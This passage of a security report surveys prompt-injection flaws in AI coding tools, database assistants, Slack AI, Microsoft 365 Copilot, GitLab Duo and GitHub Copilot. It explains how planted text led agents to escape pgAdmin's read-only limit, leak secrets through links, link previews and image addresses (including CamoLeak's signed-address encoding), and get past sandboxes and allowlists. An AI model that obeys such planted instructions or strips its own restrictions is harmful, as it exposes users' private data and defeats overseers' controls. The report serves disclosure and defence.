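There is a good case for this position because software projects normally contain build scripts and tests that run with the developer's full permissions. Someone who trusts and then builds a malicious project may already have lost control of the computer, with or without an AI assistant, so a flaw that depends on the same mistake gives the attacker little that is new. The defence fits GhostApproval and the declined EMBRACE reports, where the malicious material was in the project itself, better than it fits the Copilot flaws that began with a stranger's issue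 or web page.

Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information. If a prompt names one file and the agent changes another, the user's consent is "formally present but substantively empty". This is a strong answer to Anthropic's point about the approved edit. Claude Code asks about individual edits even inside a trusted directory, so trusting the directory does not settle everything, and the user can fairly expect the prompt to name the file that will change.

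The VS Code flaw in EMBRACE is a harder case, because no approval prompt misled anyone and the only dispute is over what trusting a project covers. Microsoft can argue that trusted code could have read the same files anyway. But a developer may trust a project in order to work on it and still expect viewing a page to be harmless, as it would be in an ordinary browser. Whether that trust should extend to a browser with weaker rules depends on whether users could have known the rules were weaker.

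Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, told Zorz that AI tools are unusable in an untrusted project, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'" and the prompt gives no protection. Weizman offered no figures for this, and Anthropic's figures are about approval prompts, which people see far more often than trust prompts. The design of the products supports the claim that the tools are unusable without trust. VS Code's Restricted Mode turns AI agents off, and Claude Code won't start a session until the user has trusted the directory. A cautious developer could inspect the project before trusting it, but a large project takes a lot of reading, and many people would want the assistant's help with it.

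Not all vendors use Microsoft's criteria for what counts as a vulnerability. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) covers a flaw in Amazon Q's background program in addition to the one Wiz reported. Opening a malicious project could automatically run commands from its configuration files, but only if the user had trusted the workspace. Microsoft might have rejected the report because of that condition, but AWS assigned a CVE and fixed the flaw.

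Anthropic has not applied the rule consistently either. It declined the report on Claude Desktop that Forever filed on 23 July, then accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day. Cornelißen describes the two reports as equivalent. If the user's trust in the folder had settled the matter, Anthropic should have declined both. Two reviewers may simply have reached different conclusions, but in that case the threat model was not clear enough to guide them.

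Wiz also supports its position by saying that most vendors treated GhostApproval as a vulnerability and fixed it. By its own account, three of the six vendors had done so, and two had acknowledged the report without releasing a fix. Among the four that had taken a clear position, the split was therefore three to one.

Claude Code now warns users about links that lead to sensitive files. Wiz noticed the warning in recent versions and wrote that Anthropic had declined to comment on whether Wiz's report had prompted it. On 7 July 2026 Anthropic replied that it had shipped the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report, after an internal security review. It added that the refusal to comment had been an automatic reply. If that is right, Anthropic did not reject the report and then quietly act on it.

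Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected, although that version came after the warning. Perhaps the warning did not appear in the situation Wiz tested, or one of the two companies has a version number wrong. Either way, Anthropic had already decided that users should see where a link leads, while maintaining that a prompt without this information was not a vulnerability.

Anthropic's position on GhostApproval also fits poorly with the figures it published six months later. In February, it cited the user's approval of an edit as one reason the flaw was outside its threat model. In August, it argued that such approvals can become a habit and that software reviews commands better. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can hold users responsible for decisions it knows they often make carelessly. But Anthropic's own test suggests those decisions stop few attacks.

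## What has gone wrong in database clients?

A client can also let an agent act within a fixed limit without asking for approval each time. pgAdmin 4, for example, lets its AI Assistant run queries on its own as long as they only read data. That limit has failed twice since the assistant appeared in March 2026.

The assistant turns questions in everyday language into SQL queries. It may first run a few queries to see what the tables contain. Letting it run these without approval seemed safe because of the read-only limit. In pgEdge's introduction to the assistant, the pgAdmin developer Dave Page described the limit as part of a "strict safety boundary" and wrote that the assistant "cannot modify your data".

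### How a query could escape the read-only limit

On 18 June 2026 the pgAdmin project disclosed CVE-2026-12045, a flaw that let its AI assistant modify data despite a read-only limit. To enforce the limit, pgAdmin opened a read-only transaction, sent the model's query, and then cancelled the transaction. A transaction is a group of commands that the database treats as a unit, and PostgreSQL blocks all changes to data until a read-only transaction ends.

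According to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, pgAdmin did not check that the model had sent a single, read-only command. PostgreSQL can accept several commands in one message, and one of them can end the current transaction. Any commands after that ran without the read-only limit, and pgAdmin's cancellation came too late to undo them. As with the fault that let Copilot edit its own permissions in VS Code, the agent could remove its own restriction.

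To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to plant instructions where the assistant might read them, such as in a table row or a comment on a table. The severity assessment in GCVE's entry assumes the attacker has a low-level account that can write to the database, though text a customer enters in a web form might also work. The victim only had to use the assistant normally on a database that contained the planted text.

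The possible harm depended on the permissions of the victim's role, PostgreSQL's term for a database account. The assistant runs its queries under the user's role, so the escaped commands had the user's permissions. If the role could not change data, the attacker gained little. If it had ordinary write permissions, the attacker could alter or delete data. The most dangerous cases were superusers, whom PostgreSQL exempts from most permission checks, and roles allowed to run programs on the server. Either could give the attacker remote code execution on the database server. pgAdmin is an administration tool, so powerful roles are probably common among its users.

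The PostgreSQL project, which issued the CVE, scored the flaw 9.0 under version 3.1 of the scoring system and 9.4 under version 4. It added that 8.0 would be defensible under the older version, because the model doesn't always follow planted instructions and the worst outcome requires a highly privileged role. The flaw's effect varies so much between users that no single score can describe it well.

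The flaw was present from the assistant's first release, which pgAdmin announced on 6 March, and remained for 15 weeks. pgAdmin's *Version 9.16* (2026) credits Isaac Chen with reporting it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12045* recommends no workaround, because either none exists or the available ones don't meet the company's criteria. Users could reduce the damage by connecting with a role that had fewer privileges. Many were never exposed, because pgAdmin's AI features do nothing until someone configures a model provider, as pgEdge explains.

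### The first repair used the wrong parser

pgAdmin 9.16 checked the model's text before sending it to the database. The text had to contain exactly one command, beginning with one of six words that normally introduce a request to read data. It kept the read-only transaction as a second safeguard, because some commands that begin with those words can also make changes.

pgAdmin counted the commands with sqlparse, a Python library that is separate from PostgreSQL. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, sqlparse and PostgreSQL could differ on where quoted text ended. An attacker could therefore write text that sqlparse counted as one harmless query but PostgreSQL treated as several commands, including one that ended the transaction. PostgreSQL has used the quoting rule that caused this mismatch by default since version 9.1, so ordinary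 installations were vulnerable.

The developers then considered a fix that did not depend on sqlparse. PostgreSQL can prepare a command before running it, and it rejects attempts to prepare more than one at a time. The fix instructed the database driver, the library pgAdmin uses to connect to PostgreSQL, to prepare the model's query. But the driver silently ignored this instruction when a certain connection setting was blank, as it is in pgAdmin unless an administrator fills it in. The fix looked correct in the code but would have protected nobody on the default settings.

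The final repair changes the setting on the separate connection that the assistant uses, so it works whatever the administrator has configured. In a test on PostgreSQL 18, the attack succeeded with the default setting, but PostgreSQL rejected it with the new one.

pgAdmin's *Version 9.17* (2026), dated 30 July, credits Kai Aizen with reporting the second flaw and openly calls the earlier fix incomplete. Users who had installed version 9.16 promptly were exposed for another six weeks to an attack they had reason to think was closed. Lutra Security reproduces the scoring notes for the new CVE, which give it the same 9.0 as the first because it is the same vulnerability "surviving an incomplete fix".

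Version 9.17 also fixed a similar mistake in pgAdmin's Import/Export tool, which does not use AI. The tool checked a query under one set of quoting rules and passed it to a program that used another. Programmers made this kind of error long before AI assistants existed, but the assistant made it easier for outsiders to exploit. An attacker can leave text in a table and wait for the model to submit the crafted query on a user's behalf, whereas with the Import/Export tool somebody has to submit it to pgAdmin.

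### Where to enforce the limit

pgAdmin's second failure supports a general rule, that the component that executes a command should also enforce the limits on it. In version 9.16, sqlparse judged the text but PostgreSQL ran it, so an attacker could exploit any difference between them. The first failure is less straightforward, because PostgreSQL was already enforcing the read-only transaction, but the model's text could end that transaction. The rule therefore needs an addition: the restricted text must have no way to lift the restriction.

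This type of fault was public knowledge before pgAdmin had an assistant. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) described it in Anthropic's reference connector for PostgreSQL, a sample MCP server that other developers could use or copy. It also recommended the fix that pgAdmin adopted eleven months later, which was to send the query as a prepared statement so that PostgreSQL would reject it if it contained more than one command.

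Anthropic was also slow to fix the fault in its connector. A researcher reported it in November 2024, eight days after the first release. Anthropic corrected the source code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but did not release a corrected package. In August 2025 people were still downloading the faulty package about 21,000 times a week. Zed Industries, which makes the Zed editor, had released a fix for its own copy on the same day that Datadog sent it one.

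The strongest protection is a database role without write permission, because PostgreSQL will then refuse a change however the attacker words the command. AWS recommends this after two flaws in its PostgreSQL connector, which checked queries against a list of forbidden inputs. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports that the list was incomplete, so planted text could change data even in read-only mode. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a more serious bypass that could run commands on the database server. As with pgAdmin, it required a superuser or a role allowed to run programs, and it affected only customer-managed servers. Both bulletins date from September, although HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) dates the fixed version's release to 25 June.

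Other products have tried to recognise safe queries by their text, with similar results. ProxySQL is an established program that sits between applications and a MySQL database, and its makers later added an interface for AI agents. Sawicki explains in *CVE-2026-48774* that the interface's read-only tool checked a query's first word and searched the rest for forbidden phrases, but its database connection accepted several commands at once. In Sawicki's test, the database ran a harmless command and then a second one that renamed a table, but the tool reported only the first command's result. The makers fixed the flaw in version 4.0.9.

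A better parser doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Postgres MCP Pro, another connector, parses each query and checks its functions against an approved list, but Forkast reported a gap in that check. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes another connector that failed to enforce its read-only mode.

There may be many more such cases. *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) reports that the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only mode in 14 connectors, including MariaDB's official one. The figure warrants some caution because Vivek's company sells an alternative and the article misdates Datadog's study by eight months. But the flaws it describes match the cases above: incomplete lists of forbidden commands, checks that missed a second command, and unchecked text inserted into queries.

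Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers with an automated tool and described flaws in three that connect to databases:

- Apache Doris's connector checked the query but not the database name that it combined with the query. Apache issued a patch in December 2025, about a month after Akamai's report.
- Apache Pinot's connector accepted queries without a login and barely checked them. StarTree, its maker, added a login option but left the weak check in the code.
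- Alibaba's RDS connector gave out information about the structure of a database without a login. Alibaba declined to fix it.

Three in 300 would be a good result, but Akamai calls them representative samples of a broader problem and gives no total.

A restricted database role does not prevent every problem. Datadog points out that when several users share a database connection, one person's commands can alter its settings and disrupt the next person's queries. pgAdmin avoids this because its assistant opens a new connection for every query.

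A restricted role is also inconvenient to add to an existing database client. The client already logs in as the user, so its developers can add an assistant without asking anyone to set up a new account. Many users don't have permission to create an account, and an administrator would have to decide what the new one could read. A vendor that wants the assistant to work immediately therefore has a reason to give it the user's role and restrict it in software.

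Microsoft (2026) describes a different design in its SQL MCP Server, which offers the model only the tables and operations that the current role may use. The protection still depends on the server's configuration, and Microsoft's own simplified example lets anonymous users perform every operation on a table of customers.

### Data can leak even when the assistant only reads

A read-only limit on an assistant protects data from changes, but the assistant may still help an attacker steal the data. The best-known example is a connector from Supabase, which provides PostgreSQL databases to app developers. Like the pgAdmin assistant, the connector sits between a model and a user's data, though it is not part of a database client.

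Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a scenario from the security company General Analysis. A developer uses Cursor with the Supabase connector to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions planted by an attacker, and the agent copies secrets from a private table into that ticket's conversation, where the attacker can read them. The connector alone met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

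The agent could read the private table because the connector used a role exempt from row-level security, the rules that decide which rows of a table each user may see. Supabase argues in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that the connector did not bypass those rules, which "remain fully enforced", although it acknowledges that the connector had higher privileges in this case. Both statements can be true, but the rules don't protect a customer's data from an agent they don't apply to.

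Read-only mode would have stopped the theft in this scenario, because the agent could not have written the secrets into the ticket. Supabase's documentation already recommended that mode. Read-only mode would not have helped if the agent had another way to send data out, and Supabase calls prompt injection the main concern even in that mode. pgAdmin's fixes have the same limitation, because they stop the assistant from making changes but do not reduce what it can read.

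Supabase first tried to make the model more resistant to instructions contained in query results. It surrounded the results with warnings not to follow such instructions, tested this on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk, but Supabase concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough" and now advises customers never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live data of a working product. This is sound advice, though Supabase admits that many of its customers build directly on their production databases.

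Supabase's documentation for the connector now describes a stronger read-only mode, which runs queries as a database user without permission to write. The database therefore enforces the limit, as AWS recommends, but customers have to turn the mode on.

Supabase stated in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through the connector. General Analysis had demonstrated a possible attack rather than discovered a real one, so the two accounts don't conflict. On Hacker News, a Supabase engineer complained that General Analysis had not followed the company's disclosure process or answered its messages.

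### Why other clients have few published flaws

pgAdmin is the only database client with a substantial public record of flaws in its AI features. DBeaver, another popular client with an AI assistant, has a single CVE in the third-party listing cve.yack.one, and it concerns the handling of XML files. DBeaver's notes for version 26.1.2 mention two security fixes, neither related to AI. Nobody seems to have published a CVE for the AI features of SQL Server Management Studio, Microsoft's own client, either.

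pgAdmin's assistant may be worse designed than the others, but there are more ordinary explanations. The project publishes a great many CVEs of every kind. pgAdmin (2026) announced eight in May, the June release fixed seven, and pgAdmin (2026) counted seven more in its August announcement. Only three of those 22 were in AI features. The third, CVE-2026-7817, was a conventional web flaw in the settings for model providers, which could expose local files or make pgAdmin send requests on an attacker's behalf. Researchers were evidently examining the whole product, and the project was willing to give their findings public identifiers. Other clients may simply have attracted less scrutiny.

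The assistants are also new, and some organisations will have left them off. But in the first release of pgAdmin's AI features, the menus stayed visible even when an administrator had disabled the features. pgAdmin's *Version 9.14* (2026) corrected this mistake in April.

Connectors have a longer record partly because they are easier to study. Many are small, single-purpose programs with public source code, and Akamai's tool could examine hundreds of them. Trend Micro found an SQL injection flaw in another of Anthropic's archived reference connectors, the one for SQLite, and reported that Anthropic planned no patch. To test the assistant in a full database client, a researcher has to install the client, connect it to a database and a model provider, and work out which of the client's many features the model can access.

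## What has gone wrong in chat platforms?

In August 2024, PromptArmor, a company that monitors the security of AI products, reported a flaw in Slack AI that let an attacker steal what a colleague had written in private. Slack AI was then less powerful than pgAdmin's assistant. It could search a company's messages and answer questions about them, but it could not alter data or run commands.

### How a public message could expose a private one

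Slack divides a company's workspace into channels. Any member can search and read the public channels, including those they have never joined, but only members of a private channel can see its messages. Slack AI drew on everything the person asking was allowed to see, so a single answer could combine public and private messages.

In the attack that PromptArmor demonstrated, the victim had saved an API key, a password that lets one program use another, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker, who had an ordinary account in the same workspace, created a public channel with no other members and posted instructions for the model there. When the victim later asked Slack AI for the key, Slack's search found both messages and passed them to the model. The model followed the attacker's instructions and produced what looked like an error message, with a link for logging in again.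 The link's address contained the key, so clicking it sent the key to the attacker's website.

The attacker had no access to the private channel and did not need to know what it contained. The victim had no reason to know that the public channel existed, since it appeared only to people who searched for it. The attack met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, with the link as the means of sending the data out.

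The theft would also have been hard to trace. Slack AI is supposed to cite every message that contributes to an answer, but here it cited only the victim's own. The attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results either. In a second demonstration, a request to summarise a manager's messages produced a link to a website the attacker chose, and Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly random.

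### Why an ordinary search rule became a weakness

Letting all members search public channels is a sensible rule for a workplace. Before Slack AI, a strange message in an empty channel could at worst confuse the few colleagues who came across it. Slack AI made such messages more dangerous because its search retrieved messages relevant to the user's question. Anyone who could guess what a colleague might ask about could write a message for the search to find, and the model might then follow the instructions in it.

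Slack's permission checks worked throughout the attack. Slack promises that AI searches will never show a result that its regular search would not, and the attack did not break that promise. The victim was allowed to read both messages, and only the victim received the answer.

David C's rule, which lowers a model's privileges to those of the author of any text it reads, would have stopped the theft, because the model would have lost access to the victim's private channel once it had read the attacker's message. But Slack AI would then rarely be able to combine public and private messages, and doing so is much of the reason to have it. Restricting the links in its answers limits users far less, although the model remains just as easy to mislead.

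### Two accounts of the risk

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August 2024. Slack replied five days later that the evidence was insufficient. It argued that the information in PromptArmor's first video had been in a public channel, where any member could find it, and that "this is intended behavior". PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August so that customers could change their settings. Slack released a patch the same day and announced it on 21 August.

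Slack was right about the search rule in its first reply but misunderstood the report, in which the attacker's message was public but the key was private. The erratic citations may have caused the misunderstanding. Slack wrote that the reference in the video pointed to a public channel, but the citation in PromptArmor's published example points only to the private one.

In its announcement, Slack (2024) no longer defended the behaviour, but it described the danger narrowly, saying that under "very limited and specific circumstances" someone with an account in the same workspace could "phish users for certain data". Slack had no evidence that anyone had gained unauthorised access to customer data. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, it promised to notify affected customers if it found any such evidence.

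The attack required an account and a click, as Slack said, but it differed from typical phishing, which usually means tricking people into handing over a secret, for example by typing a password into a fake login page. Here the model had already put the secret into the link. PromptArmor also pointed out that insiders were a known problem on Slack, and that the flaw let them reach private channels they did not belong to. An outsider who had stolen one employee's login could have done the same. PromptArmor sells protection against this kind of risk, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger, although it also praised Slack's security team for responding promptly.

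PromptArmor's and Slack's accounts differ most in what they cover. On the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI began using uploaded files and connected drives in its answers. PromptArmor thought an attacker might no longer need a Slack account, because an employee could download a document with hidden instructions and upload it to Slack. It had not tested this, because it finished its tests before the change. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack did not answer a question about files. Slack's announcement did not explain what the patch changed, so customers could not tell whether it covered files.

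### What Slack has changed since

Slack now has protections that it calls AI guardrails. It says they include a filter on web addresses to prevent phishing, checks on the format of answers, and "context engineering" to reduce the risk of prompt injection. The address filter matters most here because the key left through a web address. In *Slack AI Agent Security Risks*, the security company Adversa AI says the filter blocks known bad patterns but answers can still contain clickable links. If that is right, an attacker could still try an address that the filter does not recognise.

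Administrators can also adjust a content filter whose default setting is meant to block prompt attacks. However, Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) explains that this filter analyses users' queries. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the query was innocent and the hostile text was in a message that the search retrieved, so a filter on queries would have missed the attack.

The same article describes two other measures that would not have stopped the attack. Slack's models have no outbound network access, but in the attack the victim's browser contacted the attacker's website. Slack also checks permissions in real time, so when a company withdraws someone's access to a document, the change applies from that person's next query. This helps with a problem Slack acknowledges, that AI systems inherit employees' often excessive access and use it on a much larger scale. It does nothing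 about messages the user is rightly allowed to see.

Slack's assistant has become an agent. Adversa AI reports that, by default, the assistant can send messages and edit canvases (Slack's shared documents) without asking the user to approve each action. Adversa AI also reports that nobody has published an independent test of the isolation around Slack's models, so customers must rely largely on Slack's own description.

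Slack has also been giving other companies' assistants, including Claude and Perplexity, access to its conversations through an MCP server and a search interface. Both access methods apply the user's permissions, and administrators can decide which data and tools each assistant may use. But Slack describes its guardrails as protection for its own AI features. When another company's assistant displays the answer, that company has to deal with any dangerous links in it.

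CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24764* describes a flaw in OpenClaw, a purpose-built personal assistant that people run on their own devices. When connected to Slack, OpenClaw could copy a channel's topic and description into its system prompt, the part of the input that holds the developer's instructions. Developers normally try to mark outside text as less trustworthy, but this design gave the Slack text more authority than the user's request. The flaw has a low severity score of 3.7, and version 2026.2.3 fixed it.

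Chat messages can reach an assistant that has no connection to the chat platform. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that attackers could take over Google's Gemini assistant through message notifications on Android phones. Slack's guardrails cannot control what Gemini does with a notification.

### Link previews can send data without a click

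The attack on Slack AI failed if the victim ignored the link. An older feature of chat platforms, which Slack calls "unfurling", can remove the need for a click. When somebody posts a link, the platform often fetches the page automatically to show a title and picture below the message.

Link previews are mostly harmless when people write the links, because the address contains only what the sender chose to include. But planted instructions can make an assistant write a link to an attacker's website with private data in the address. As soon as the assistant posts the message, the platform opens the link to build the preview and so sends the data to the attacker. Images in an assistant's answer can leak data in the same way, including on code hosts.

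Rehberger described this danger in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. By default, Slack previews links in messages from apps as well as from people. Slack's servers request the linked page, so blocking suspicious websites on employees' computers would not stop the preview. On the day Slack announced its patch, Willison (2024) wrote about the problem, noting that Discord has the same feature and calling this a vulnerability "I hadn't thought about before".

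Developers can turn off previews for the messages their Slack apps post by changing two settings. Previews are on by default, so every developer who connects a model to Slack has to know about the danger and remember to turn them off.

AI agents in chat apps can leak data through link previews. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, which news sites covered in February 2026, describes a public test that let people check their own combinations of agent and chat app. OpenClaw leaked data through Telegram in its default configuration, although users could turn the previews off. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also names Slack, Discord, and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents. The results came from people who chose to take part, so they don't show how common the problem is. They also don't show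 that every agent on a listed platform leaks data.

PromptArmor thinks that chat companies should offer settings for link previews, ideally for each channel, and that agent developers should use them. This split makes sense because the chat company controls previews but may not know that a model wrote the link, while the agent's developer knows about the model but may never have thought about previews. It would be safer for chat platforms to leave previews off for all messages from apps until a developer asks for them. Ordinary apps would lose some convenience, but users would no longer depend on every developer knowing about the problem.

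### Microsoft 365 Copilot and Teams

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product from GitHub Copilot, works across Microsoft's office software and can search a user's email, files and chats in Teams, Microsoft's chat platform. Researchers have found several ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Cowork, a newer agent in the same software, and Teams had a different role in each.

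| Flaw | Fixed | How the instructions arrived | Part played by Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | May 2025 | In an email | Chat history was within Copilot's reach, and a Teams service carried the data out |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | In a link that the victim clicked | One possible way to send the link |
| Copilot Cowork sandbox bypass | August 2026 | In planted text or an add-on | Among the services an attacker could take data from |
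| ReLeak (three flaws) | September to November 2026 | In an email | Chats were within Copilot's reach |

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot that an attacker could exploit by sending an email, without the victim clicking anything. If the victim later asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved that email, instructions in the email could make Copilot send out the most sensitive information it had gathered for the answer. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, reported the vulnerability to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it on its servers.

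Microsoft had safeguards against such attacks, and Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* how each one failed. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but missed an email written as if its instructions were for the human recipient. A filter removed links and images from outside websites, but recognised only some of the ways to write them. Copilot could therefore include in its answer an image that the victim's browser would try to load automatically.

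The last barrier was a list of approved websites from which the browser could load images. The list included Teams, and one Teams service, which *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) identifies as a preview service, would fetch content from any address it received. An approved list offers little protection if it includes such a service. The browser contacted only Microsoft, as the policy required, and Microsoft's server then passed the stolen data to the attacker.

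Ravia lists Teams chat history among the material that Copilot could retrieve, so private chats could have leaked if they were relevant to the victim's question. But the attack did not start from a Teams message, and Ravia does not describe anyone stealing one. No one had found evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping email from outside the company separate from internal documents in the model's input, and basing access on where a text came from. They accept that Copilot might then miss useful information. A strict privilege rule would have much the same drawback for Slack AI.

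A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a similar theft that took one click on a link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address and filled in Copilot's search box. In an ordinary search engine, such a link only runs a search, but Copilot treated the words as instructions from the user, so outsiders could use the link to give it commands.

The remaining steps resembled EchoLeak. Microsoft's software made images in Copilot's answers harmless only once the answer was complete, but the browser loaded them while the answer was still arriving. The approved list included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from other websites. Bing was already on the list when Ravia published it in 2025. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak was incomplete in this respect, because it closed the route through Teams but left a similar one open.

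Varonis lists email, calendars, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage services, as data an attacker could steal. It also lists "other indexed business content", which might include chats, though Varonis doesn't say so. It mentions Teams only as a way to send the victim the link, along with email, Slack and WhatsApp. Microsoft rated the flaw (CVE-2026-42824) critical and has fixed it.

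Teams data was more clearly at risk in Copilot Cowork, which can act on a user's data as well as search it. Microsoft runs the agent's code in a sandbox that is meant to block network access. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes how code inside the sandbox could still exchange messages with an attacker's server. The code could come from a prompt injection or from a "skill", a package of instructions and scripts users can add to the agent. PromptArmor lists Teams among the services whose data an attacker could take, but it demonstrated the attack with Outlook email. Pressing the stop button ended the agent's turn but left programs running in the background, so the theft could continue.

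The team that found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more no-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. As with EchoLeak, each attack began with an email that the victim did not have to open. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that got past a documented block on outbound traffic. Microsoft had fixed all three flaws by 15 November, and Cato knew of no real-world attacks using them.

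*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products, but the flaws support its view. Almost two years after Microsoft learned that an unread email could make Copilot leak data through an image, researchers disclosed another way to do it.

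## What has gone wrong on code hosts?

Code hosts are even more open to outsiders than email or chat, and open-source software depends on this openness. Anyone with a free account can usually open an issue on a public project, comment on it, or propose a change to the code, which GitHub calls a pull request and GitLab calls a merge request.

Maintainers of public projects often keep an employer's private code on the same site, under the same account. When a maintainer asks an assistant to explain a stranger's pull request, the assistant reads the stranger's text with the maintainer's access. In May 2025, Willison pointed out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's official MCP server met all three conditions for data theft by itself, because it could read strangers' issues, reach the user's private projects and submit pull requests. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had shown that an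 issue in a public project could make an agent connected to the server reveal private information about its user.

### GitLab Duo: an image as the way out

Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* tested which parts of a GitLab page an outsider could use to give Duo instructions. The researchers planted instructions in source code, in the descriptions and comments of issues and merge requests, and in commit messages, the short notes that accompany each change. Duo followed them in every location because it read everything on the page to give a helpful answer. The instructions could also be invisible to people. For example, the researchers used GitLab's feature for typesetting mathematical formulas to write white text on a white background.

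Duo could read anything the user could, including private projects that weren't open in the browser. In the main demonstration, the victim asked an ordinary question about a file in a public project, and Duo leaked code changes from a private one. It could have leaked confidential issues in the same way, including reports of unfixed vulnerabilities.

The data left in the address of an image in Duo's answer, which the victim's browser requested without waiting for a click.

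GitLab made two mistakes in how its website displayed Duo's answers. The site converted each answer to HTML, the language of web pages, while the text was still arriving, when it wasn't always clear whether a piece of HTML was a code sample to show to the user or a working part of the page. Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar timing problem in SearchLeak a year later. GitLab also relied on DOMPurify, a widely used filter that removes scripts but by default leaves images, forms and links in place. Those defaults are reasonable for a stranger's comment, because the stranger doesn't know the reader's secrets and so can't put them in an image address. But Duo had access to those secrets, and a stranger could influence what it wrote.

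Legit Security reported the flaw on 12 February 2025 and published it on 22 May, after GitLab had stopped Duo from displaying images and forms that point outside gitlab.com. Legit Security says GitLab also acknowledged the prompt injection as a security issue and fixed it, but describes only the change to the display. Techzine, however, reported that GitLab did not regard some of the prompt injection as a security issue.

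The difference matters because some of the attacks did not need an image, so a limit on images does not prevent them. Duo could recommend a malicious software package or tell a reviewer that a malicious merge request was safe.

### CamoLeak: when the trusted site forwards the data

GitHub already had a restriction much like GitLab's. In *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Willison described how, in June 2024, GitHub fixed a flaw that leaked data through images in the VS Code version of its assistant by blocking images from untrusted domains. ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM had the same flaw earlier. On GitHub's website, a content security policy, which tells the browser where it may load material from, allowed images only from GitHub's own domains.

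Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains how one of its researchers got around that policy in June 2025. The outsider's text was in a hidden comment in the description of a pull request. GitHub supports such comments so that people can leave notes that don't appear on the page. The project's owner received the usual notification, but it did not show the hidden text. Copilot Chat read the text whenever a user asked about the pull request, and it had access to that user's private repositories (stores of a project's files and their history).

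The stolen data left through Camo, a GitHub service for displaying images from other websites. When someone puts such an image in a project's documentation, GitHub replaces its address with a signed Camo address. Camo checks the signature, fetches the image and passes it to the reader's browser, which never contacts the other website. If an attacker adds stolen data to a signed address, the signature becomes invalid.

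The signature prevents changes to an address, but a model can still choose among several valid ones. If an attacker prepares *k* signed addresses in advance, each request from Camo reveals which one the model chose and so carries up to log₂ *k* bits of information. Even two addresses would be enough to encode any secret, although slowly. Legit Security prepared one for each letter and symbol it might need. In its tests, Copilot leaked the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project, and a search for cloud passwords also returned a result that Copilot could send out.

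Stricter checks on addresses would not have helped, because every address was genuine. GitHub turned off all images in Copilot Chat and told the researcher that the flaw was fixed as of 14 August 2025. This suggests that GitLab's fix, which still allows images from gitlab.com, is safe only if no service there forwards requests to outside sites as Camo did.

Removing images may not have blocked every way to leak data. In an earlier version of the attack, Copilot put the private data in a link that the victim had to click, much as in the Slack AI case. Legit Security does not mention any change to links.

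Legit Security rated the Copilot Chat flaw 9.6 and published it in October. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), lists coverage from 8 October and at one point attributes "realized harm" to the flaw. Legit Security describes only its own tests, so the label should not be taken as evidence of a real theft.

### RoguePilot: an issue that becomes the prompt

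Duo and Copilot Chat leaked data only after the victim asked a question. GitHub Codespaces, a cloud development environment based on VS Code with Copilot included, sent Copilot a prompt automatically. Orca Security found that when a developer started a codespace from an issue, Copilot immediately received the issue's description as its prompt.

This is a convenient way to start work on a bug, but it puts a stranger's words where the user's request would normally go. Training a model to prioritize the user's instructions helps little if the software presents the stranger's text as the request. Orca called the flaw RoguePilot. As with CamoLeak, the stranger's instructions could be in a hidden comment.

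The rest of the attack combined faults that also appear in code editors:

- Copilot was supposed to stay within the project folder, but the check did not follow symbolic links. The attacker could include such a link in a pull request, and Copilot could then read a file of secrets elsewhere in the environment. Wiz found the same kind of mistake in GhostApproval, where the assistants changed files through links.
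- The file contained an access token that GitHub creates for each codespace. The token usually covers only one repository, but allows changes to it as well as reading.
- VS Code can automatically download a schema, a description of what a data file should contain, from an address given in the file. Copilot could therefore send the token out by creating a file whose schema address contained it. SecurityWeek notes that creating the file required no approval.

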